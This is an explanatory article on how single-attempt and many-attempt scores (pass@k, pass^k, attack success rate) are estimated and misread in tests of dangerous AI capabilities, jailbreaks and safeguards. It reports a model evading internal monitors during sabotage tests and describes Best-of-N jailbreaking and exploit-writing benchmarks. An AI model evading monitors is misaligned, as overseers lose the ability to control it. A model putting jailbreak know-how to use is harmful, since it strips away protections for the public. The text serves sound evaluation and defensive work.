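# Single-attempt and many-attempt scores in tests of dangerous AI capabilities and of AI safeguards

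## What single-attempt and many-attempt scores measure

A large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots and coding assistants, can give different outputs to the same prompt. People who test what a model can do, or what it will refuse to do, therefore often run it on each task several times. They mark each attempt, meaning one run of the model on a task or one try by an attacker, as a success or a failure. They can then report either the share of attempts that succeed or the share of tasks on which at least one attempt succeeds. These two numbers can differ widely. The difference matters a good deal when the task is dangerous, such as writing a working cyberattack, and when the test concerns the safeguards meant to keep the public from using that ability.

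### Why the same prompt gives different outputs

A language model writes in tokens, each a word or a piece of one. At every step it computes a probability for each token in its vocabulary, and the software that runs the model usually picks the next token at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature adjusts the probabilities. *Beyond Pass@k* (Jiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) explains that a higher temperature flattens them, so unlikely tokens come up more often, while at temperature zero the model always picks the most likely token. Two runs of the same coding prompt at a nonzero temperature may differ only in the name of a variable, or they may use different algorithms.

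Outputs still vary at temperature zero, although in theory they should not. Computers round when they add numbers of very different sizes, so the order of the additions affects the last digits of the result. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, by the AI company Thinking Machines, shows that this order depends on how many users' requests a server processes together, which changes with traffic and is not visible to any single user. If two tokens have almost equal scores, a difference in the last digit can change which one the model picks. According to *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026), the effect is large enough to invalidate benchmark results that don't account for it.

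The variation grows when the model works as an agent, calling tools such as a search engine or a command line in a loop and reading the results before its next step. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) describes how one different token can lead to a different search query, then a different observation, then a different plan. In its running example, a customer-support agent that receives the same message in several runs may ask a clarifying question in one, look up the account in another and recommend escalation in a third. Web pages and databases also change between runs, which fixing the random draw does not prevent.

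### Four scores on one example

Suppose that a model complies with a certain harmful request once in 100 tries, on average, and that the tries are independent.

Pass@1 is the chance that a single attempt succeeds, here 1%. Testers usually estimate it by averaging the results of many attempts, so a "single-attempt" score may well be based on hundreds of runs.

Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If p is the chance for one attempt, all k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k, and so

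pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

With p = 0.01 and k = 100, the chance of at least one success is about 63%. It is below 100% because some batches of 100 tries contain two or three successes and others contain none.

Pass^k (read "pass hat k") measures reliability. It is the chance that all k attempts succeed, which for a single task is p^k. In the example, it falls to 0.01% with just two attempts.

The attack success rate at k, or ASR@k, is the chance that at least one of k attacks gets past the model or its safeguards. It is calculated like pass@k, but with an attacker's attempts instead of the model's, so ASR@100 in the example is also 63%.

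| Tries | At least one success (pass@k or ASR@k) | Model refuses every time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 99% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 90.4% |
| 100 | 63.4% | 36.6% |
| 500 | 99.3% | 0.7% |

Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, use the same formula to show that a 1% chance of success per attempt becomes about a 60% chance of at least one success in 90 attempts. They add that the formula may not hold for an attacker who learns from each failure, or for a set of requests that differ in difficulty.

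Published scores are averages over many tasks, so two models with the same single-attempt score can have very different many-attempt scores. Suppose two models are tested on the same 100 harmful requests. Model A always complies with one request and never with the other 99, while model B complies with each request 1% of the time. Both have a pass@1 of 1%. With 100 attempts at each request, model A's score stays at 1% and model B's rises to 63%.

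Real models show a similar pattern. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, sampled two Llama 2 chat models repeatedly on 100 harmful prompts under 49 different sampling settings. The single-response success rate stayed near 20% under almost all settings and changed only at the highest temperatures. But the share of prompts with at least one success in 49 responses rose with temperature. A higher temperature lowered the chance of success on many prompts but raised it on others from practically zero to slightly above zero, and those small chances add up over 49 tries.

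### Where the measures come from

Many-attempt scores began in program synthesis (automatic program generation), where a computer can check each output at once and a failed attempt has little downside. *SPoC* (Kulal, Pasupat and colleagues, 2019) describes a system that translates pseudocode, an informal line-by-line description of a program, into C++. Its main measure was the "success rate at B", the share of problems for which the system produces an accepted program within B trials, where each trial is one compilation and one run against test cases. The best method reached 44.7% with 100 trials, compared with about 25% for the most likely translation alone. The system tried candidate programs in order of probability and used compiler errors to guide its search, so even this early score measured a guided search limited to B trials rather than B independent attempts.

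Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, credited Kulal and colleagues with the measure, called it pass@k and supplied the estimator that most later work uses. They tested Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing code, on 164 hand-written Python problems with automatic tests. Codex solved 28.8% with one sample per problem and 70.2% with 100. For three of the problems, they give the chance that a single sample passes as 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005. By the formula above, the chance that at least one of 100 samples passes is almost 100% for the first two and about 39% for the third.

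Chen and colleagues also noted that pass@k amounts to letting an oracle that already knows the tests pick the best of the k samples. For a further-trained version of Codex, 100 samples contained a correct program for 77.5% of the problems, but choosing one sample per problem by the model's confidence in its text solved 44.5%. A person can therefore use the ability that a high pass@k measures only if they can recognise the attempt that worked.

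*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) proposed pass^k, the chance that an agent completes a task in all k attempts, for uses such as airline customer service, where the agent must succeed consistently. It contrasted this score with pass@k, which suits the discovery of solutions. The two scores are the same at k = 1. In simulated customer-service conversations, OpenAI's GPT-4o completed about 61% of the retail tasks on a single attempt, but the chance that it completed a task eight times out of eight was only about 25%. If every task had carried the same 61% chance, the eight-attempt figure would have been about 2%, so the agent must have completed some tasks almost every time and others seldom. Newer agent benchmarks such as *T1-Bench* (2026) report both scores. Which score matters depends on the user. Jiang and colleagues point out that an engineer who deploys a coding agent runs it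 once and needs it to work.

### Kinds of test, and whose success counts

A dangerous-capability test measures whether a model can carry out a harmful task, such as exploiting a software flaw. Testers often switch off the model's safeguards or use a helpful-only version (one without refusal training), so that refusals do not hide what the model can do. Safeguards here include refusal training, classifiers (separate programs that screen prompts and answers), monitoring and account bans.

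A refusal test sends a model harmful requests and measures the refusal rate, the share of responses in which the model declines. In a jailbreak test, an attacker disguises or rewrites the request to get the model to comply. In a prompt injection test, someone other than the user places hostile instructions in a web page or email that an agent reads while doing a task for the user.

In a monitoring test, testers tempt or instruct a model to misbehave and see whether a system that watches its actions notices. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the report of tests and safeguards that OpenAI published with the model, describes tests in which the model could sometimes evade the company's internal monitors when testers asked it to carry out sabotage tasks.

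Success belongs to a different party from one kind of test to the next.

| Test | A success means | Whose success | Chance of at least one harmful outcome in k attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capability | the model completes the harmful task | the model's | pass@k |
| Refusal | the model declines | the defender's | 1 − pass^k |
| Jailbreak or prompt injection | the attack gets through | the attacker's | ASR@k |
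| Monitoring | the monitor catches the misbehaviour | the defender's | 1 − pass^k |

In the last column's formulas, the defender's pass^k is one minus the attacker's ASR@k, because a model resists all k attacks exactly when none of them succeeds.

The word "pass" can mislead a reader who is used to coding benchmarks. *DUMA-Bench* (Aleksandrov, Kochnev and colleagues, 2026) tests the security of agents, and a run passes if the agent breaks none of the task's security rules. In 1,960 runs without an active user, pass^1 was 0.731, which is equivalent to an attack success rate of 0.269. A 73% pass rate is partly reassuring in this test, but it would be alarming in a test of skill at cyberattacks.

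The label "attack success rate" is also ambiguous. Nguyen and colleagues count a request as broken if any attempt succeeds, so their rate can only rise with more attempts. *The Great Pretender* (2026) counts a request as broken only if all k attempts succeed, so its rate falls as k grows. This second rule is pass^k applied to the attacker. It measures how reliably a jailbreak works, but it would be a poor measure of the danger from someone who needs the jailbreak to work only once.

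### Two scores in one release decision

A frontier safety framework is a developer's published policy tying dangerous capabilities to required safeguards. It sets capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability that call for stronger protection. A developer may treat a particular test score, called an indicative threshold, as a sign that the model is near one of these levels. When GPT-6 Astra met the Critical threshold for cybersecurity in OpenAI's framework, the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI strengthened its protections against harmful use of the model. The decision to release a model therefore draws on evidence about both what the model can do and how well the safeguards work.

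Suppose a developer tests for dangerous capabilities with pass@k over many attempts, and tests safeguards with a refusal rate over single responses. The developer then knows what a persistent user could get from the unprotected model, and what a user who gives up after one try would get from the protected one. But the release decision depends on what a persistent user could get from the protected model, which neither score measures.

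Chouldechova and colleagues argue that two attack success rates are comparable only if they estimate comparable quantities, which a single-shot rate and a best-of-many rate do not. They liken the mismatch to a medical trial that compares two-year survival under a new drug with three-year survival under the old one. They also cite a comparison from the literature in which one jailbreak method scored 89% and another scored 31%. The higher-scoring method had 392 responses per request in which to find a success, while the other had one. A request with a 1% chance of success per response would yield at least one success in 392 responses about 98% of the time, with no special skill on the attacker's part.

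The same gap appears in refusals even without an attack. Nguyen and colleagues gave a small Llama 2 model 50 harmful requests in their original wording. In the main comparison, none of the model's plain answers counted as a success under their strictest check, in which a second language model scored how specific and convincing each answer was. When they made each request 100 times, half of the requests produced at least one success under the same check. Some of that rise may come from scoring errors, because the outputs included incoherent and unrelated text, and the judge had 100 chances per request to mistake a failure for a success. But a single refusal was plainly weak evidence that the model would keep refusing.

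In 2026, laboratories use both single-attempt and many-attempt scores for capabilities and for safeguards, sometimes within a single system card, so no one correction fits every score. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI gives average rates of safe answers to difficult requests, but for jailbreaks over several turns it counts the model as successful only if it withstands all n attacks. It scores prompt injection as an average per query in one test and as the chance of a breach within 1, 10 or 15 attempts in another. Capability scores vary too. On SRE-Bench, a test of working out what a program does without its source code, noze's *GPT-6 Astra* lists a first-attempt score (88.0%) and a score within four attempts (99.2%), while the ExploitBench result, according to Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, pools five attempts per vulnerability. Anthropic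 reports one class of misbehaviour by its model Mythos 5.1 as a share of monitored completions, below 0.01%. This single-attempt rate would still allow up to 100 cases in a million completions.

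## Calculating the scores from repeated runs

Testers cannot observe p, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, so they estimate scores from c, the number of successes in n runs of a task. The estimate for pass@1 is c/n. Estimating pass@k for larger k takes more care, because one obvious shortcut gives a score that is too low and another gives one that is far too high.

### One task

The direct way to measure pass@10 is to run a task ten times and note whether any run succeeded. For one task this gives either 0% or 100%, so the result is very noisy. Chen and colleagues reduce the noise by making more than k runs and using every group of k that the runs contain. Write C(a, b) for the number of ways to choose b items out of a. The n runs contain C(n, k) different groups of k, and C(n − c, k) of those groups consist only of failures. The share of groups with at least one success is therefore

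pass@k ≈ 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k).

If the runs are independent, each group of k runs contains a success with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k, which is the true pass@k. The formula averages over these groups, so it is unbiased even though they overlap: if many testers repeated the whole experiment, their estimates would average out at the true pass@k. The formula requires n to be at least k. If fewer than k runs failed, it gives 100%, because every group then includes a success.

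Suppose 2 of 20 runs succeeded and the tester wants to estimate pass@10. A random group of ten runs misses both successes only if both are among the other ten runs. The probability of this is 10/20 × 9/19, or about 24%, so the pass@10 estimate is 76%. In general, for n runs with c successes, pass@k is estimated by multiplying the terms (1 − k/i) for i from n − c + 1 to n and subtracting the product from 1. This avoids calculating large binomial coefficients such as C(200, 100), which has 59 digits.

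The shortcut is to put the observed rate of 10% into 1 − (1 − p)^k with k = 10, which gives 65%. This "plug-in" estimate is equivalent to drawing ten runs from the 20 with replacement, so the same run can be drawn more than once, and a repeat adds no new chance of success. To see the effect, suppose p really is 10%, so the true pass@10 is 65%, and many testers each make 20 runs.

| Successes in 20 runs | How often this happens | Plug-in estimate | Unbiased estimate |
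|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12% | 0% | 0% |
| 1 | 27% | 40% | 50% |
| 2 | 29% | 65% | 76% |
| 3 | 19% | 80% | 89% |
| 4 or more | 13% | 89% or more | 96% or more |
| Average over all testers | | 57% | 65% |

Testers who see exactly two successes would get a more accurate score from the plug-in estimate, but they can't know that. On average across all testers, the estimate is eight points too low. This is because the curve 1 − (1 − p)^k rises steeply at small p and then flattens, so underestimating p lowers the score by more than an equal overestimate raises it.

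Chen and colleagues found that the gap between the plug-in estimate and the true score does not fully close even when n, the number of runs, is more than five times k. The gap shrinks as n grows, so a model can also look more capable merely because someone ran it more often. In a test of dangerous capabilities or of jailbreaks, the plug-in estimate understates the risk.

The same counting works for pass^k, which requires all k runs to succeed. The estimate is C(c, k) / C(n, k). If a model refused a harmful request in 18 of 20 runs, the estimated chance that it refuses ten times out of ten is 24%, which is 100% minus the 76% above.

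An unbiased estimate can still be far off in any one test. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues, 2025) gives the variance for a single task as (1 − p)^k − (1 − p)^(2k) when the number of runs, n, equals k. If the chance of success on each run, p, is 10%, the pass@10 estimate from ten runs has a standard deviation of 48 percentage points. With 20 runs, it falls to 29 points. Averaging over many tasks reduces it further, so a benchmark score can be fairly precise even though the scores for its individual tasks are not.

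### Many tasks

For a set of tasks, the tester calculates pass@k for each task and then averages the results, rather than putting one success rate pooled across all tasks into the formula.

If a model complies with one of ten harmful requests 20% of the time and never complies with the other nine, its average compliance rate is 2%. Calculating ASR@100 from that pooled rate gives 1 − 0.98^100, or 87%. But 100 attempts at each request would almost certainly succeed at least once on the first and would never succeed on the other nine, so the true ASR@100 is 10%. The pooled estimate is too high because it treats every request as having a 2% chance of compliance on each attempt.

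Both errors arise because the curve is concave. Random noise in the estimate for one task biases the plug-in score downward, while replacing real differences between tasks with their average pushes the pooled score up. The two errors can't be relied on to cancel, because the size of the pooling error depends on how unequal the tasks are, which can't be determined from the overall rate.

The 87% is the chance that at least one of 100 users gets a harmful answer if each sends one of the ten requests, chosen at random. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) derives separate formulas for an attacker who tries a fresh request each time and one who keeps trying the same request. A company watching its incoming traffic may want the first formula. ASR@k measures the success of the second kind of attacker, such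 as someone who wants one particular set of instructions.

A tester therefore has to keep n and c for every prompt. If n is the same for every prompt, it is enough to list how many prompts had no successes, how many had one, and so on. Anyone can then calculate the score for any k up to n, which isn't possible from the overall rate alone, as the earlier example of models A and B showed.

### No successes at all

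A fair amount of risk can remain even if all n runs failed. In that case, the unbiased and plug-in estimates are both 0% for every k. The usual margin of error is also zero, because it is proportional to √(p(1 − p)), where p is the observed success rate.

The standard approach is to ask how large p could be before a clean record became surprising. All n runs fail with probability (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives an upper limit at 95% confidence, which is close to 3/n when n is large. After 300 clean runs the limit is about 1% per attempt. For 100 attempts it becomes

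1 − 0.05^(100/300) = 63%.

So 300 refusals in a row are consistent with an almost two in three chance that somebody who asks 100 times will get through. The true chance may well be zero, but these results are not enough to establish that.

If none of n runs succeeds, the 95% upper confidence limit on ASR@k is 1 − 0.05^(k/n), which depends only on the ratio of k to n. Lowering that limit to 5% takes about 58 runs, all without a success, for each attempt the attacker is allowed.

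| Attempts by the attacker | Clean runs needed to keep the limit at 5%, for one prompt |
|---|---|
| 1 | 59 |
| 10 | about 580 |
| 100 | about 5,800 |
| 1,000 | about 58,000 |

If 300 different prompts are each run once with no successes, the limit of about 1% applies to the set's average success rate, which limits the set's ASR@100 to 63%. Any single prompt's p could still be as high as 95% at the same confidence, because it was run only once. If a few runs do succeed, an exact binomial interval replaces the formula above. One example is the Clopper–Pearson interval, which Kazdan and colleagues point to for rare events.

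### Predicting many attempts from few

The unbiased estimator can only give a score for k attempts if each prompt was run at least k times, so k can't exceed the number of runs, n. Developers whose users can try tens of thousands of times will seldom run every prompt that often, so they need to predict the score for larger k.

In early work, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024, *Large Language Monkeys*) looked for a simple curve relating scores to the number of attempts. They ran models up to 10,000 times per problem in mathematics and programming. Gemma-2B, a small model from Google, solved 0.02% of a set of competition programming problems with one attempt and 7.1% with 10,000. For most models and tasks, the logarithm of pass@k was roughly proportional to k raised to a fixed exponent (a power law). The fit was visibly poor for one model on formal mathematical proofs. The Pythia family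 of models solved none of the programming problems in 10,000 attempts, so there was no curve to fit.

A power law is surprising here because the chance of failing any single problem k times in a row is (1 − p)^k, which falls exponentially and hence much faster. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) explained in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* that a few problems with tiny chances of success slow the fall in the average. If the chances are spread evenly between 0 and 100%, for example, the average share of problems still unsolved after k attempts is 1/(k + 1), which is a power law. Schaeffer and colleagues proved that the average follows a power law only if the distribution of chances near zero does too. The theory also explains why jailbreak success against Llama 3 8B rose faster than any power law. Every prompt in that set succeeded within the budget of attempts,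 so there were no very hard prompts to slow the average.

The success rate at large k therefore depends almost entirely on the hardest prompts, which a small test measures worst, so it is risky to extrapolate from the early part of the curve. Suppose the unsolved share is 0.9/k + 0.1/k^0.1. It falls from 100% at one attempt to 17% at ten, and a straight line through those two points on logarithmic axes predicts 0.5% at 1,000 attempts. The true value is 5%, because the second term shrinks more slowly and by then makes up nearly all of the unsolved share.

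Kazdan and colleagues describe this problem and others. The points on the curve are not independent, because they come from the same runs, and some are more precise than others. In their tests, line fitting sometimes predicted pass rates above 100%. Their predictions were more accurate when they modeled how the chance of success varies across prompts and gave each new run to the prompt with the fewest successes so far. More runs on an easy prompt add little, since at large k it makes almost no difference whether a prompt succeeds 25% or 75% of the time.

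#### The Beta model

Feng and colleagues apply the same idea to Best-of-N jailbreaking, an attack that resubmits varied versions of a request until one works. They assume that the per-attempt chances across prompts follow a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, α and β. The fit uses the success count for each prompt, so it treats a prompt with no successes in 100 tries as probably hard, while the plug-in treats it as impossible. For large k, the share of prompts that remain unbroken then shrinks in proportion to k^(−α). Their best version starts from the measured rate at n attempts:

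ASR@k ≈ 1 − (1 − ASR@n) × (n/k)^α.

If 80% of prompts break within 100 attempts and α is 0.3, making ten times as many attempts halves the unbroken share from 20% to 10%, so the predicted share broken within 1,000 attempts is 90%.

The Beta model was tested on 159 harmful requests from the HarmBench collection, using 12 combinations of three attack methods, two target models (Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini) and two automated graders. From 100 attempts per request, it predicted ASR@1000 with an average error of 1.66 percentage points. (The paper's introduction gives 1.25, but 1.66 matches the detailed results.) The plug-in estimate, calculated for each prompt and then averaged, was off by 12.04 points and was usually too low. In the worst case, the Beta model predicted 82.5% and the plug-in estimate 67.0%, while the measured rate was 88.6%.

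Accuracy depends on the number of prompts as well as the number of runs. With 80 prompts instead of 159, the average error rose to 2.1 points, and with 40 it rose to 2.9. In simulations with 159 prompts, the fitted parameters were almost as precise with 50 runs per prompt as with 1,000, whereas adding prompts continued to improve their precision.

A Beta distribution assumes that every prompt has some chance of breaking, so the predicted ASR always approaches 100% as k grows. Feng and colleagues offer a version in which some share of prompts is unbreakable and the curve levels off below 100%. But a few hundred runs are too few to tell an unbreakable prompt from one that breaks once in 10,000 tries. The choice between the two versions therefore depends more on judgement about the safeguards than on the counts, and it can determine the prediction for very large k.

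#### Whether the curve changes shape

In *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026) report that a strong attack can change how the unbroken share falls with repeated attempts. They compared plain harmful requests with requests that included text crafted by an attack method. Without the added text, the unbroken share after k attempts fell slowly, like k^(−ν) for some exponent ν. With it, the share fell faster for weaker models such as Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, with an extra exponential factor, e^(−μk). A stronger model, which they call GPT-Turbo-4.5, still followed the slower power law under attack.

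In their explanation, the rate of progress depends on the safest prompts. If some prompts almost never produce a harmful answer, they form a long tail and progress is slow. But if the attack gives even the safest prompt, for example, a 1% chance of a harmful answer per attempt, the chance that any given prompt produces none in 1,000 attempts is at most about 0.004%. A forecast that extrapolated the slow trend would then badly understate the risk.

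Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, disputes both the fixed power law and the reason for the exponential phase. Biroli attacked small open models with 10,000 random variations of each of 400 harmful prompts. On Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, the exponent rose from 0.1 at two attempts to above 2 at several hundred. The curve then turned exponential when the hardest prompt accounted for most of the remaining failures. When Biroli repeated the calculation on random subsets of the prompts, this change came later in larger subsets, as one would expect if it comes from the limited size of the test set.

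Both accounts accept that any finite set of breakable prompts must end in an exponential phase, but they disagree about what the phase means. If Biroli is right, an ASR that rises rapidly towards 100% shows that the test set has run out of hard prompts, and requests outside the set may take many more attempts to break. The subset experiment is good evidence for this reading in Biroli's own data. However, Biroli tested random noise and scrambled letters, not optimised attacks, so the experiment does not rule out that the crafted text in the Kempner experiments also removed the safest cases.

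Biroli replaces the Beta distribution with a log-normal one, which has a thinner tail of very hard prompts. Fitted on up to 100 variations of each prompt and extended to 10,000, the log-normal model predicted the unbroken share to within a factor of about 1.2 on average for two Qwen models, while the Beta model was off by factors of 1.7 and 1.9. However, the fit used a lot of data, with 300 responses to each variation, or 30,000 per prompt. Biroli also shows that, for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a fit that drops the prompts with too few successes to measure makes the typical single-attempt success rate look about twice as high as a fit that keeps them and counts them as "below what we could detect".

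The Beta model has the better record on varied attacks for a tenfold extrapolation, while Biroli's does slightly better on two small models for a hundredfold one. Neither has a published test at the scale where it would matter most. Kazdan and colleagues had 10,000 attempts per problem to check against, so they could not detect success probabilities below about one in 10,000, and they note that developers need predictions for k several orders of magnitude higher. A simple check is to fit the model on the first 30 runs of each prompt, predict the result at 300, and compare the prediction with the held-out runs.

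### Dependent attempts and new attacks

Every formula so far assumes that attempts at a prompt are independent and have the same chance of success. Kazdan and colleagues exclude methods that use earlier results, such as code repair guided by error messages or a jailbreak that an attacker rewrites after each refusal. An attacker who learns from earlier attempts becomes more likely to succeed, so predictions based on independent attempts tend to be too low.

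Dependence can also lower the score. Suppose that half of all rewordings of a request succeed 20% of the time and the other half never do. A tester who picks one wording and runs it 100 times has about a 50% chance of seeing a success. A tester who rewords the request every time is almost certain to see one. Both testers would report 100 attempts, and the average success rate per attempt is 10% in both tests. Biroli proves more generally that, for the same number of responses, fresh wordings never do worse than repeats of one wording. The number of runs is therefore hard to interpret unless the report also states what changed between them.

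A fitted curve also applies only to one attack method. Feng and colleagues found that, against GPT-4.1-mini, random text changes did worse on a single attempt than a trained attack model called ADV-LLM, but overtook it by the 15th attempt. A tester who compared the attacks at k = 1 would have chosen the wrong one for a forecast at k = 1,000. Feng and colleagues warn that a different set of requests can change the fit too.

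The best sampling temperature can depend on the number of attempts. For one of the early Codex models, Chen and colleagues found that it was 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100. A developer who measures at the low temperature and extrapolates to many attempts will understate the success rate of a user who can raise the temperature.

### Errors by the grader

A computer program or another language model usually decides whether an attempt succeeded. If this grader wrongly passes 1% of failed attempts, pass@1 rises by at most one percentage point. The effect on pass@k can be much larger, because one wrong pass among the k attempts is enough to count as a success. If the errors are independent, a model that never succeeds would score about 63% on pass@100.

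The share of false successes also grows with k. Suppose a model always solves 50 of 100 tasks and can never solve the other 50, and the grader wrongly passes 1% of failed attempts. With one attempt per task, about 1% of the apparent successes are false. With 100 attempts, about 32 of the unsolvable tasks have passed by mistake, so 39% of the successes are false. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) reports this pattern for programs that pass their tests but contain subtle bugs. The easy tasks are solved early, leaving hard tasks, where a pass is more likely to be an error. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) proves that among mathematics problems with one pass in N attempts, the expected share of false passes rises steadily with N. Human experts who rechecked a sample of answers found the same trend, and language models used as graders underestimated it.

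An audit by Biroli shows how large the problem can be for harmful requests. Two automated graders scored the same responses from Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. Granite Guardian flagged 4.4% as harmful, and the HarmBench classifier flagged 0.3%. Biroli then labelled 500 responses by hand without seeing the graders' verdicts. Only 14% of the responses flagged by Granite Guardian were harmful, compared with 79% of those flagged by the HarmBench classifier. On the 20 hardest prompts, almost all of Granite Guardian's flags were false, and it wrongly flagged about 1.4% of responses. At that rate, 100 attempts would produce at least one false jailbreak on about three-quarters of those prompts.

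Graders also miss harmful answers. Three of 96 responses that both graders passed as safe turned out to be harmful. Both graders passed 3.8 million responses in that experiment, so the harmful ones they missed may well outnumber those they caught. An error in the answer key can also make success impossible at any k. Brown and colleagues traced one model's failure to reach 100% on a set of school mathematics problems to one wrong reference answer.

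Running the grader several times and taking the majority verdict helps only if the grader's mistakes are random. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) gives a counterexample in which 40% of answers are right. The grader always accepts 90% of the right answers and always rejects the other 10%. Of the wrong answers, 60% are each accepted 75% of the time, and the other 40% are each accepted 5% of the time. With one verdict per answer, 56% of the accepted answers are right. Taking the majority of many verdicts lowers this to 50%, because the grader now always accepts the wrong answers it previously accepted 75% of the time.

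False flags can be corrected by reading the flagged responses. Subtracting a fixed error rate does not work, since Biroli found that false flags were far more common on some prompts than on others. The score at large k depends mainly on prompts with only one or two successes, so a person can read just those few responses, correct the counts and recalculate the score. To find missed successes, the person also needs to read a random sample of the responses that the grader marked as failures.

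## Choosing the number of attempts in a dangerous capability test

With a 5% chance of success per attempt, pass@1 is 5%, pass@12 is 46% and pass@30 is 79%. Developers have used all three in tests of dangerous capabilities, according to a 2025 table by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that compares AI companies' safety practices. OpenAI reported pass@12 on hacking challenges and often pass@1 on tests of self-improvement, which measure how well a model can do AI research. Anthropic reported pass@30 on hacking challenges and pass@5 on long virology tasks. Two models with the same 5% chance per attempt on hacking challenges could therefore have scored 46% at OpenAI and 79% at Anthropic.

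For multiple-choice questions on biological risks, OpenAI used consensus@32. The model answers each question 32 times, and the tester grades only the most common answer. This is much stricter than pass@32, which counts a question as correct if any of the 32 answers is right.

### Scores in two system cards from September 2026

OpenAI reports GPT-6 Astra's SRE-Bench scores at both one and four attempts. The benchmark has 262 compiled programs, and the model must meet six separate objectives to solve each one. DAPLab's *SRE-Bench* explains that experts wrote the underlying software from scratch, because a model that had already read the source code could recognise a program instead of analysing it. OpenAI's launch announcement compares Astra with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The last column below shows the score that four independent attempts would have achieved if every program had been equally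 hard.

| Model | One attempt | Four attempts | Four attempts, if all programs were equally hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 88.0% | 99.2% | 99.98% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 55.9% | 68.7% | 96.2% |

Three more attempts turned 93% of Astra's failures into successes, but only 29% of Sol's. Most of Sol's failures therefore came from programs it could hardly ever solve, while Astra mostly failed on programs it could solve on another try. Readers need both scores to see this difference. The announcement also reports each model's highest score across reasoning-effort settings, which adds a little more selection because one setting will come out ahead by chance alone.

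ExploitBench tests whether a model can turn 41 known flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine in the Chrome browser, into working attacks. Sixteen flags mark its progress on each flaw, from reaching the faulty code to running code of the attacker's choice. OpenAI makes five attempts at each flaw and gives full credit if any attempt reaches that last stage. If none does, it counts every flag captured in at least one attempt. This can give more credit than the best single attempt would. For example, if one attempt captures six flags and another captures two different ones, the model gets credit for eight. Astra scored 100% under this method.

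Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 relies more on averages. The two are the same model with stricter and looser safeguards, respectively. On ExploitBench, Mythos 5.1 captured a mean of 11.80 flags per trial, or 74%, without extra prompting. Across all 410 runs, including those with extra prompting, it produced 222 full exploits (54%). Anthropic also gives a score based on three randomly chosen trials per flaw. None of these numbers is directly comparable with OpenAI's pooled 100%.

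In another test, Anthropic gave models five trials at each of 50 categories of crash in the Firefox browser. Mythos 5.1 wrote working exploits in 245 of its 250 trials (98%). Even if all five failures were in the same category, its pass@5 would be 98%, so the choice between one and five attempts hardly matters. The choice could matter a great deal for the weaker Claude Opus 5, which succeeded in 131 trials (52%). Its pass@5 could be as low as 54%, if the successes were concentrated in 27 categories, or as high as 100%, if they were spread over all 50.

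Anthropic also tested whether a helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1 could run influence campaigns on simulated social media. It ran each of two scenarios eight times at the highest difficulty and reported median scores of 29.5 and 28.5 out of 32. A median doesn't show how well the best run went, but with medians this close to the maximum, the best run could not have scored much higher. Anthropic called the evidence inconclusive because scores were near the test's ceiling and the simulated users may respond differently from real people.

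External testers also use both kinds of score. CyScenarioBench contains ten long hacking scenarios that require planning and recovery from mistakes. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, reports an average success rate of 59% and at least one success on nine of the ten scenarios. If each scenario had the same number of runs, the average on those nine was about 66%. Neither Irregular nor OpenAI gives the number of runs per scenario, which matters because succeeding at least once on nine scenarios would be impressive with two attempts at each but much less so with 50.

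### Recognising success, retrying and surviving failure

Pass@k measures what a person can get from a model if that person can recognise which attempt worked, has the resources to make k attempts, and can continue after failed ones. If any of these conditions fails, pass@k overstates the danger.

An attacker who writes an exploit against a private copy of some software usually meets all three conditions. The exploit either gives control of the program or it doesn't. A failed attempt uses only computing power, and nobody else sees it. The attacker can then reuse one success against every machine with the same flaw, so pass@k is a natural measure, with k set by the attacker's budget.

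Even here, the attacker needs an accurate copy of the target. In one of OpenAI's expert-led tests, Astra broke into a widely used browser after 29 hours. The experts later found that the build it had attacked lacked some of the protections in the public version, and Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt its exploit. An attacker who could not check the exploit against the real product might have wrongly assumed that the first version would work.

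#### Advice that the user cannot check

A novice who asks for laboratory advice is much less able to tell which answers are sound. Anthropic's red-teamers, who probed Mythos 5.1 for help with biological and chemical weapons, found quantities that were wrong by a factor of ten or more, and figures for yields and doses that were guesses. Users who knew how to challenge the model caught such errors more often, while others carried them into their plans. If one answer in ten is sound, pass@10 can be high even though a novice can't tell which answer to use. Testing each answer in a laboratory would also take time and materials.

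Pass@1 fits a novice who follows the first answer, while consensus fits one who asks many times and follows the most common answer, which requires counting but no expertise. The consensus score depends on how the wrong answers are distributed. Suppose a model is right 40% of the time on a question. If its errors are spread evenly over three wrong options, the right answer wins a vote among 32 responses more than 80% of the time. If all its errors fall on the same wrong option, the right answer wins only about 13% of the time. Pass@32 would be almost 100% in both cases.

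If the threat is a trained scientist, pass@k for a small k may be reasonable, because an expert can recognise more of the good answers than a novice can. The appropriate score for the same model can therefore depend on who is using it.

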